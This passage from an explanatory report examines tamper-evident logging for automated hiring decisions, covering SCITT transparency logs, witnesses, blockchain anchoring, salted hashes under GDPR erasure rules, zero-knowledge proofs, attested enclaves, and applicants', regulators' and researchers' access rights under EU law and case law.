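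Two features of Certificate Transparency do not carry over to hiring. Certificates are public, so anyone can search the logs for suspicious ones, whereas nobody should be able to browse rejected job applications. Browsers also refuse certificates that are not in the logs, whereas a job rejection takes effect even if it is never logged. The employer could add a similar check by having its email provider block any rejection that lacks a receipt. This would at least stop accidental omissions, although a manager could still reject someone by telephone or by never replying.

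### The IETF's SCITT architecture

In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues extend the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. They had software in mind when they designed the architecture, called SCITT (supply chain integrity, transparency and trust). A company could use it to record a statement that it tested a particular release, for example. But they designed the formats for other uses too.

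For a hiring decision, the employer would sign a statement containing the hash of the record and send it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets out what it accepts. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. The applicant can check the receipt offline with the service's public key. The service must log its policy so that an auditor can repeat the checks the service made at the time. An employer can register one statement with several services and attach all their receipts. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines how to encode receipts so that software from different companies can read them.

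The SCITT architecture requires that a service never show different logs to different readers, but lets the service choose how to ensure this, with methods such as trusted hardware, agreement among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A buyer who needs protection against split views should therefore ask a SCITT service which witnesses, if any, check its log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat SCITT as the standard example of a transparency log for AI agents, and pair it with attestation, which addresses how a record was produced.

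The core architecture became an IETF standards-track document in June 2026. In late November, the working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed the rest still in progress. The specification of how software talks to a transparency service had been approved and was with the editors. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one detailed receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had only just adopted another. The list also includes 39 related drafts, most of them individual proposals and many about AI agents. They cover receipts for agents' actions, records of refusals, and ways to show that a log is complete. One had been discontinued. An employer can build on the core standard now, but the formats for agents' decisions could change completely.

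### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the agent filter, Aegis, over 1,000 consecutive actions. The delay was no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the actions and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These times cover the whole interception, including a network round trip, a risk scan, a policy check and the creation of signed, hash-chained records. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay.

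Hashing probably accounts for very little of that delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds per event for their complete system, roughly 170 times less than Aegis, though on different hardware and with a different task. Each event took 512 bytes. At those rates, 100,000 hiring decisions a year would need five seconds of computing and 51 megabytes of storage. Most of the events were synthetic, with only 38 from real agents, and the measurement excluded network transmission time.

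High volumes are manageable too. The 2009 prototype by Crosby and Wallach handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. A platform that moderates ten million posts a day averages 116 a second. None of these tests measured the work of protecting keys, running witnesses and answering applicants whose receipts fail. That work is likely to cost an employer far more than the computing.

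### Blockchain anchoring or a witnessed log

A public blockchain is another place to publish top hashes. Thousands of independent computers keep copies of the chain, and old entries on a large chain are extremely difficult to rewrite. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the recorder groups events into batches and puts a 32-byte hash for each batch on the chain, so no applicant's data leaves the employer.

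The researchers ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure the computation needed, and estimated fees from that. Anchoring one hash for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the same rates, an employer that anchored once every working day would pay about $1,700 a year on Ethereum or 57 cents on the cheaper network. Fees fluctuate widely, so these figures are only a guide.

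The table compares four places to send a daily top hash.

| Where the hash goes | What the employer would need to show two versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority, which signs the hash and the time | Nothing; it could have both versions stamped | Low |
| Supplier's log | The supplier's help | Almost none |
| Log with five witnesses, four of whom must sign | Three dishonest witnesses | Low; mainly the witnesses' time |
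| Public blockchain | A second account that some readers mistake for the real one | From under $1 to about $1,700 a year |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They base this on analysis and did not test the alternatives. They also overstate the blockchain's advantage, because a reader must still learn which account belongs to the employer, and under their scheme the employer publishes that itself. If it names one account to the regulator and another to the insurer, it can again present them with a split view. Two conflicting hashes for the same period from the same account, however, would be plain evidence of misconduct.

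The blockchain also stores only the hash, so it cannot replace records that disappear when an employer goes bankrupt. And an employer can delay anchoring while it decides what to write, unless somebody is watching the schedule. A witness has reason to notice a late top hash, because it expects to sign each one on schedule.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Witnesses are the better choice for this log because the employer and its supplier can name them in their contract, and the applicant can check whether they include a union or regulator. Blockchain anchoring makes more sense when the agents dealing with each other belong to companies with no earlier relationship, or when all the plausible witnesses depend on the same employer. The two can also be combined,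 since putting a witnessed top hash on a low-fee network costs little.

### False records that pass every check

If recruiter 17 clicks "reviewed" without opening the applicant's file, the witnesses will still countersign the top hash and the applicant will still get a valid receipt for a false entry. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues say that SCITT does not prevent dishonest statements but makes it possible to hold whoever makes them accountable.

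A judge or manager may mistake a string of successful checks for evidence that the review happened, when they show only that the employer recorded a review before it sent the rejection. But the recruiter can no longer change her recorded account. If the document system shows that nobody opened the file that day, or the door records place her outside the building at 14:05, she cannot change the time of the review to the previous afternoon.

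## Limiting what the log reveals

The hash chains and witnesses that make changes to a log detectable also make it hard to delete anything from it. Suppose the employer stores the rejected applicant's whole application inside a hash chain. EU law requires the employer to delete the application once it has no further reason to keep it. An auditor who then recomputes the chain will find a break at her record and may suspect tampering. The log can also reveal the supplier's trade secrets, or show applicants which answers lift a score over the cut-off, which the employer would rather they didn't learn.

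### Storage limitation and erasure

The storage-limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. Article 17, the right to erasure, lets a person demand deletion of data that the organisation no longer needs or should never have held. The exceptions include legal duties to keep the data and the need to bring or defend legal claims. If the applicant asks in August for her June application to be deleted, the employer can probably refuse while she could still sue. The exceptions stop applying at different times for different applicants, so the employer must be able to delete one record without altering the others.

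The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, applied these rules to blockchains, one kind of unalterable log, in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines do not fully cover ledgers that a single organisation runs for itself, such as the employer's log, but the EDPB suggests that the same safeguards could be useful there. It does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for keeping data. An organisation that never planned for deletion may have to delete its whole chain, which for the employer would mean destroying half a million records to remove one.

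Correcting a record is easier, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes cancel an earlier one. If the applicant did hold a forklift licence, the employer can append a correction and leave the recruiter's mistake visible to an auditor.

The log also reveals information about the recruiters. The times at which recruiter 17 opened each file show how fast she works and when she takes breaks. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) similarly explain that location data a taxi firm collects to plan routes also relate to its drivers, because the firm can see when they stop for a break. The press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises a 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses them. A recruiter's written reason, such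 as "Lacks the required forklift licence", is therefore likely to be personal data about both the applicant and the recruiter.

Replacing a recruiter's name with "recruiter 17" gives her little protection from colleagues who know the rota. Deleting the review times would protect her better, but it would destroy the best evidence of whether she read the file. The employer could instead keep the times in a separate store that only investigators can open, and forbid managers from using them to measure performance.

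### Storing content apart and logging a salted hash

The record for the applicant who scored 41 holds only a hash of her application, and the file is stored separately. The chain depends on the hash, so the employer can delete the file later without breaking the chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would similarly let an AI agent register a hash of a conversation and store the text elsewhere, because logged conversations often contain personal or confidential details.

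A plain hash can reveal the value it is supposed to hide. Suppose a log entry is the hash of only an applicant's score, a whole number from 0 to 100. Anyone can hash each of the 101 possible scores until one matches, which takes a laptop less than a thousandth of a second. Hashing the whole record together doesn't help against someone who already knows every other field. Even a ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possibilities, which a good graphics card can work through in seconds.

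The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the recorder mixes in before hashing:

c = H(salt ‖ score)

With a 32-byte salt, an attacker would have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts for each of the 101 scores, which no computer can do. The salted hash is also a commitment, because the employer can later reveal the salt and the score to prove that the score was 41, and it can't find another salt that produces the same hash with a score of 62.

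A log's salt has to stay secret and be deleted along with the content, unlike a password salt, which websites usually store beside the hash, where a thief can read both. Each record also needs its own salt. If the employer used the same salt for every record, an applicant who received it with her receipt could work out every other applicant's score, again in 101 tries each.

An applicant who keeps her receipt can still prove what the log contained after the employer deletes its copy. This helps her if a dispute arises later, but it also means someone can still connect the remaining hash to a person.

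### Encrypting each record and destroying its key

Separate storage works less well when copies of the content are spread across backups, an independent recorder and a second data centre, because the employer would have to find and delete every one. The employer can avoid this by encrypting each application under a separate key before copying it. Destroying the key makes all copies of that application unreadable at once, including those on old tapes. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 applications a year take up 3.2 megabytes.

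The method works only if the key store allows permanent deletion. If the employer's nightly backup also copies the keys, those copies can still decrypt the data after the originals are destroyed.

An employer could also destroy keys to get rid of evidence. The log would still prove that a record existed, but nobody could read it. The log should therefore record each key destruction, with the time, the retention rule and the person who approved it. The employer must also be able to suspend destruction when a court orders it to preserve records.

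The employer can share control of the key with the independent recorder in two ways. If each holds a full copy, the employer can't destroy evidence alone, but deletion fails whenever the recorder forgets to delete its copy. If they split the key so that both halves are needed to read the record, either company can make the record unreadable by destroying its half, whether for legitimate deletion or to destroy evidence. Full copies suit the period in which a dispute is likely. The recorder's contract can then set a date for destroying its copy and require a signed confirmation.

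Encryption can also weaken over time. An encrypted file contains the whole application, so anyone who kept a copy could read it if mathematicians or quantum computers broke the cipher decades later. A 32-byte salted hash doesn't contain the application, so the employer should publish hashes and share encrypted files only among parties that have promised to delete them.

### Redacting fields and keeping the rest verifiable

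An auditor who wants to check that everyone faced the same cut-off doesn't need names or recruiters' comments. But if the log holds one hash for the whole record, she can't verify the score without seeing everything else. The recorder can solve this by hashing each field separately, with its own salt and the field's name, and combining the hashes in a small Merkle tree. The recorder then logs the tree's root as the record's hash.

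The employer sends the auditor the value and salt for each field she may see, and only the hash for the others. She hashes each value with its salt, combines the results with the hashes she was sent, and compares the outcome with the log. If the employer had changed the score or swapped two fields, the outcome would not match. SD-JWT, an IETF format for digital credentials, uses salted hashes in much the same way to let someone prove her age from a digital identity card without showing her address.

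For the applicant who scored 41, the division might look like this:

| Field | Auditor checking cut-offs | After the retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and outcome | Value and salt | Value and salt |
| Month of decision | Value and salt | Value and salt |
| Exact time | Hash only | Hash only |
| Reviewer and reason | Hash only | Hash only |
| Application | Hash only | Hash only |

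After the retention period, the employer deletes the values and salts behind the hidden fields, but it can still prove how many people scored below 50 in June 2026 and what happened to them. The month has its own row because rounding a timestamp later would change its hash. A designer who may later want a coarser value has to record it from the start.

Redaction gives the employer a new way to mislead. The employer could hide the review field in only the records where no recruiter looked at the file. So the auditor should name the fields she needs before she sees any records, and treat a record without them as a failure.

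### Different identifiers for different recipients

A shared record number such as "rec-48213" lets the supplier, the email provider and the auditor pool what they know about an applicant. The employer can prevent this by giving each recipient a different number, computed as a keyed hash of the record number and the recipient's name. The supplier might then see "7c2e" where the auditor sees "b914", and only someone with the secret key can match the two.

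The employer and the supplier still need their shared number to find missing applications, but each other party should receive its own. When a task passes from one organisation to another, Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of people and agents involved so far with a meaningless code. The organisation that issued the code keeps the key, so an auditor can still reconstruct the list by asking that organisation.

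Timestamps can link records that share no identifier. If the supplier scored one application at 14:04 and the email provider sent one rejection at 14:10, a reader can guess that the two belong together. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also point out that registering even a bare hash reveals that something happened at that moment. Registering entries in hourly batches hides the exact minute, but it also gives the employer more time to alter an entry before it is registered.

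### How authorities and courts treat the remnants

After the deletions, the log still contains hashes and perhaps some encrypted files, for which the EDPB distinguishes three cases. Encrypted personal data are still personal data, and destroying the key makes them unintelligible only until someone can break the cipher. A salted or keyed hash is also personal data while the salt or key exists. Once the organisation deletes it, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the salt was long, random and never leaked. An unsalted hash is generally not enough protection on a public blockchain.

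The EDPB is most comfortable with a commitment made under a "perfectly hiding" scheme, which even unlimited computing power could not reverse. It calls such a commitment useless once the organisation has deleted the data and the random value used to commit to them. However, a perfectly hiding scheme cannot also be perfectly binding. If future computers break the scheme, the applicant's score stays secret, but the employer could open the old commitment to show any score it liked.

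The guidelines are not fully consistent about hashes. One passage recommends a keyed hash when a record must go on a blockchain. Another, on erasure, advises against registering personal data in hashed form at all. An employer that wants to be safe under both can publish only the top hash of its tree, which covers thousands of salted records, and keep the individual hashes off any public ledger.

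Whether a remnant is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In the 2025 case, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to Deloitte. The CJEU held that coded data are not automatically personal for everyone, because the recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people. The agency itself could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them at the outset that Deloitte would receive their comments. An employer should likewise tell applicants about its recorder and its auditors, even if those companies see only codes.

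The EDPB's draft on anonymisation requires a company that processes data on the employer's instructions to judge from the employer's position whether the data are anonymous. The independent recorder would probably be such a company, so its hashes would be personal data for as long as the employer can link them to applicants. A trade union that witnesses the log for its own purposes would judge from its own position and could treat the same hashes as anonymous. Under the draft, a contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical protection but can't replace it.

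Later rulings have been cautious, including two from February 2026 that Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) describes in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*. In the first, the retailer DSG argued that it had no duty to protect millions of stolen card numbers from hackers who couldn't tell whose they were. The UK Court of Appeal disagreed, because DSG itself could identify the cardholders. An employer could therefore breach its security duty by losing a coded log, even to a thief who can't decode it.

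The second ruling concerned GERS, a French company with records of 13.4 million medical consultations, filed under about four million patient codes. France's highest administrative court held that the records were personal data, even though nobody had actually identified a patient by name. The records showed age, sex, illness and dates, and investigators from the data-protection authority had found that ordinary spreadsheet software was enough to reconstruct individual patients' care. Hiring records that keep a score, a job title, a postcode and the exact minute of rejection carry the same risk after the employer removes the names.

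The law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data to reflect the judgment, but a draft from the member states removed the change three months later (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). A compromise text of 3 September 2026 would keep the general definition but treat coded data as non-personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). That would help outside witnesses and auditors more than the employer, which can identify its applicants until it deletes the means to do so.

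### Proving a fact without showing the records

Every method so far requires the employer to reveal a value before anyone can check it. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement by letting a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether two applicants faced the same cut-off, and the employer wants to keep the cut-off secret. At the time of each decision the employer published a commitment of a kind named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen:

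C₁ = g^t₁ · h^r₁  and  C₂ = g^t₂ · h^r₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two cut-offs, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers used as salts. The public values g and h belong to a group in which raising a value to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is infeasible. Nobody knows which power of h equals g.

The regulator divides C₁ by C₂ and calls the result D. If the cut-offs are equal, the powers of g cancel and D = h^d, where d = r₁ − r₂. The employer now only has to prove that it knows d:

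1. It picks a random number k and sends the regulator A = h^k.
2. The regulator replies with a random number c.
3. The employer sends back z = k + c·d.
4. The regulator checks that h^z = A · D^c.

If the cut-offs are equal, the two sides match, because h^(k + c·d) = h^k · (h^d)^c. If they differ, D still contains a power of g, and the employer could pass only by guessing c before it sent A. If c is a random 128-bit number, the chance of guessing it is one in 2¹²⁸. The regulator never learns that the cut-off was 50, because the employer masks d with k before sending it. Software usually computes c by hashing the earlier values, so the employer can publish the proof once and anyone can check it later.

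General-purpose systems extend this to almost any program. They turn the program into a large set of equations and prove that the committed values satisfy them all. For the rejected applicant, the employer could prove that the score behind one commitment is lower than the cut-off behind another. The verifier needs the commitments, the proof and a description of the program. The commitments must predate the dispute, or the employer could choose values that make the proof work.

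### "Accountable Algorithms" and one rule for everyone

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues (2017) built a legal argument on these tools in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers. They wanted to guarantee what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation fixed its rule in advance and applied it to every case. They argue that publishing the source code is a poor way to show this, because readers can't tell whether the organisation actually ran that code, and because publication can help people game the system, as with the rules that tax authorities use to choose whom to audit.

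Applied to hiring, their method would work like this:

1. Before applications open, the employer publishes a commitment to its screening rule.
2. It publishes a commitment to each application and each outcome.
3. With each rejection it sends a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed application, gives that outcome.
4. The applicant opens her own commitment to check that it contains what she submitted. She also checks that the commitment to the rule is the one the employer published at the start.

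The employer can no longer invent a rule after seeing who applied, or use a harsher one for some applicants. If a judge later orders the employer to reveal the rule, it can't substitute a more respectable one, because that rule wouldn't match the commitment.

Kroll and colleagues extend the method to decisions that involve chance, such as the US diversity visa lottery. The State Department annulled a draw in 2011 after a programming error favoured people who applied in the first two days. Organisers can make such a draw checkable by committing to a secret number, combining it with a public random value that they don't control, and proving that they used the result. This prevents them from repeating the draw until they get the winner they want.

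The hiring process is harder to fit into this scheme because recruiters can override the model. No program describes recruiter 17's judgement, so her decision has to be an input to the proof. The proof can show that the software followed rule R3 given what she entered, but not that she held two similar applicants to the same standard.

### What proofs about models cost

Proving that a score was correctly compared with a cut-off takes a fraction of a second. Proving that a particular model produced the score takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every multiplication inside the model.

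*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters that took under 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 applications would take 25,000 hours on one graphics processor, or about a year on three. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, the proofs would cost $50,000, or 50 cents an applicant. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) reported proving a result from GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. The supplier would also have to convert its model to the whole-number arithmetic that these systems use. If it scores applicants with the original model but proves results from the converted one, the two may give different decisions for someone close to the cut-off.

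Once the employer has committed to all the scores, an auditor can choose 100 at random and demand proofs of only those, which would take 25 hours. If the supplier had secretly used another model for 5% of applicants, the chance that the sample missed all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For 1% of applicants, the chance is 37%, so the auditor needs a larger sample to reliably detect substitutions that affect few applicants.

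*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a system called ZkAudit. The company that built a model publishes commitments to its training data and parameters, with a proof that training on those data produced those parameters. An auditor can then ask a question, such as whether the training data contain a particular copyrighted image. The company computes the answer privately and returns it with a proof that the computation was correct. It must disclose the model's architecture, but not its parameters or training data. The researchers tested simple recommender systems and image classifiers, and found little or no loss of accuracy.

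Training takes the longest to prove. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with ten million parameters. At that speed, one pass through 1.2 million images would take more than two years. Checking a proof took only 130 milliseconds. A regulator could therefore check these proofs on an ordinary laptop, but a supplier would need too long to produce them for the training of a large language model.

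### Running the audit inside attested hardware

A cheaper alternative is to run the audit in a processor's secure enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. The auditor writes a program that compares rejection rates between groups, and the employer and the supplier inspect it to make sure it outputs only the rates. The processor then issues an attestation that the enclave is running that exact program, and the two companies send the enclave their encrypted records and model. The auditor receives the rates without seeing any applications.

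Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and ran standard safety tests on a Llama 3.1 model inside it. The prototype hid the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the company. This approach also takes much less computation than a proof. Zhu and colleagues (2024), who work for a company that sells such services, found that the protected mode of an Nvidia H100 processor slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%.

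The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, an employer could forge an attestation for a program that never ran. The attack requires physical access, which the employer has if the server is in its own building, so the audit should run in a data centre that neither the employer nor the supplier controls. Zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, because they depend on mathematics and correct software rather than on the machine the employer uses.

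### Whether proofs remove the need for disclosure

A proof of compliance does not show that the underlying records are accurate, although some advocates of these techniques suggest that it removes the need to open them. Suppose the software dropped the second page of the rejected applicant's CV, and the employer committed to the one-page version. The employer could still prove truthfully that model 4.2 gave that file a score of 41, that 41 was below the cut-off, and that the same rule applied to everyone. Only the applicant's own copy of the application, or a receipt for what she sent, would reveal the missing page. Similarly, a proof that every rejection had a review would still be valid if the review entries were false.

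A proof also doesn't show that the rule was fair. If the model marks people down for gaps in employment, women who took time off to raise children will score lower, and the employer can still prove that it applied this rule to all 100,000 applicants. The employer could instead prove that it rejected men and women at similar rates, but it would need to know each applicant's sex, and the proof wouldn't check whether the employer had recorded this correctly. Somebody must also decide how similar the rates have to be and whether to compare all applicants or only qualified ones, and an employer that makes these decisions itself can choose a test it passes.

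The answers can leak information as well. If an auditor learns the exact average score of 400 applicants and of the same group without one person, she can calculate that person's score from the two averages. Even perfectly zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because the property covers the proof, not the answer. The operator has to limit which questions auditors may ask, or add a little random error to the answers.

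Proofs reduce how much anyone has to disclose. With a valid proof that one rule was applied to everyone, a regulator could examine the rule and a few hundred original applications rather than collect all 100,000. The EDPB lists zero-knowledge proofs among techniques that can reduce risks but need careful testing and other safeguards.

The hiring log should use salted hashes for each field and a separate, deletable store of content from the first day. Both add almost no overhead, and nobody can add salts to records after publishing their hashes. Proofs about the cut-off are practical if the employer insists on keeping it secret. Proofs about the supplier's model are worth the overhead mainly when the supplier won't let any auditor near the model and neither side trusts the hardware.

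## Who may see the records

Salted fields let the employer show each reader a different part of a record, but the employer often prefers to show nothing. Whether it may refuse depends on who is asking and under which law. A data-protection authority can insist on seeing almost everything. The rejected applicant can insist on seeing her own record and sometimes on getting an explanation, while a university researcher has no right to see any of the log.

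### The rejected applicant

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the applicant to a copy of the data an organisation holds about her, normally within a month. From the hiring log, she can get her application as the software stored it, her score of 41 and the recruiter's written reason. She doesn't have to say why she wants them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to his dental records even though he wanted them so that he could sue the dentist.

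A person can't learn from a copy of her score how the model arrived at it. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on those words is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for the logic, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

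The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency had used one score for the phone company and sent her another, it had to explain the difference. For the hiring log, "actually" means that the employer must explain what model 4.2 and settings version 12 did on 12 June, not what the current version does. The employer can do this only if it recorded which versions it used.

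The judgment holds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation is concise or intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The employer might write, "With three years of warehouse work instead of one, you would have scored 53." To write that truthfully, the employer has to replay the decision with that detail changed.

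CK's right does not cover everything she would need to check the explanation. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores the agency had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt that list as a minimum. The rejected applicant can check that the employer has her details right, but she probably can't demand enough to recompute her score. A receipt for the rejection record would at least stop the employer from sending her a more flattering score later.

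### Trade secrets and human reviewers

The supplier may object that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the employer can't refuse for that reason alone. The employer must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

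This lets the supplier hide its model's weights from the applicant but not from the authority. The process is also slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and CK was still trying to enforce that finding when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. In a dispute that long, an employer that had deleted its log after the AI Act's six-month minimum would have no record left to explain.

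Recruiter 17's involvement gives the employer a better defence. The right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. If the recruiter considered the file and could have changed the result, the employer can argue that the right doesn't apply. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

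The log is the best evidence of whether recruiters' reviews affected the outcome. If recruiters confirmed 9,990 of 10,000 low scores after a median of eight seconds each, their reviews made little difference. The applicant cannot see those figures because they concern other people, so she may need a regulator to establish that she has a right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act would make this argument unnecessary. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the decision. It will probably have little effect in hiring cases before December 2027.

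An applicant's record also contains information about other people. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. The applicant should therefore be able to see that someone opened her file at 14:05, but she may not learn who recruiter 17 is. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that EU equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant to the successful candidate's file, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it in a discrimination claim.

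### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, two years before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases in which ride-hailing drivers tested the same GDPR rights. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes all three. In the first, Ola's drivers asked for their "fraud probability scores", their earning profiles and information on how the company allocated journeys. In the second, Uber's drivers asked how it matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their ratings. In the third, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without contacting them personally.

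The drivers won most of what they wanted. According to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, published by the University of Amsterdam institute IViR, the court recognised their right to meaningful information about the logic of matching, fraud detection and pricing. Privacy International reports that the court rejected the companies' arguments that disclosure would undermine their security and expose trade secrets. The court also found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts, so having a human reviewer did not defeat the drivers' claims.

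Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). A drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought the cases for the drivers. A single driver could hardly have pursued the company that far, and rejected applicants, who rarely know one another, have no such union.

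A supplier can still claim trade secrecy after the Amsterdam rulings. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the supplier gets a hearing before an authority or court, which may decide that the applicant needs only part of the information.

### The Platform Work Directive

An EU directive adopted in 2024 gives people who work through apps more specific rights. Platforms must tell them about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and workers can have a person review significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. The directive also covers systems that only support a human decision, so a platform can't avoid the duty by having a manager approve each recommendation.

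Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four of the 27 did so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) takes that count from EUobserver and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had found three of the four countries that met the deadline ready, while eight member states, including Germany, had not published a draft. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that most governments had not yet notified the Commission of their measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

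The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin generally cannot rely on the directive against a private delivery company and has to use the GDPR, as the Amsterdam drivers did. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice. According to Human Rights Watch, the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers.

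Estonia met the deadline with a minimal version. Its bill gave workers a right to know how algorithms affect their tasks, pay and access to work, and required a person to take part in any decision to block an account, according to dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026). The economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said platforms would bear the burden of proof when they block someone, quoted in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*. A platform that must prove why it blocked a courier needs a good log, which benefits the courier even if she never reads it.

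The warehouse applicant gains nothing from the directive, because her employer does not organise work through a platform.

### Regulators

A data-protection authority can already obtain the hiring log. Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR gives it access to all the personal data and other information it needs, both from the organisation responsible for the data and from any company that processes data for that organisation. It can therefore ask the employer for the overrides and the supplier for the scores. Neither can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, partly because the authority's staff are legally required to keep such information confidential.

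The AI Act also gives public authorities access to technical records. Article 21 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to hand over the automatic logs under its control when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. Article 74 extends the EU's general market-surveillance powers to operators, so the authority can demand records from the employer too. The authority can examine the supplier's documentation and the data used to train and test the model. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation as well.

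Authorities' powers to request logs will be of little use in hiring cases before the logging duties begin in December 2027. Since the employer and the supplier each control part of the log, an authority investigating an applicant's rejection should send its request to both. If the employer refuses or delays, investigators may have to negotiate access, and the employer may delete the log before they get it.

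### Researchers

Researchers have their strongest rights against very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU's Digital Services Act defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. The process has been open since 29 October 2025 and works like this:

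1. The researcher applies to the national regulator for digital services. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data.
2. If the regulator approves her, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information.
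4. If it objects, it must propose another way to answer the research question, and the regulator decides.

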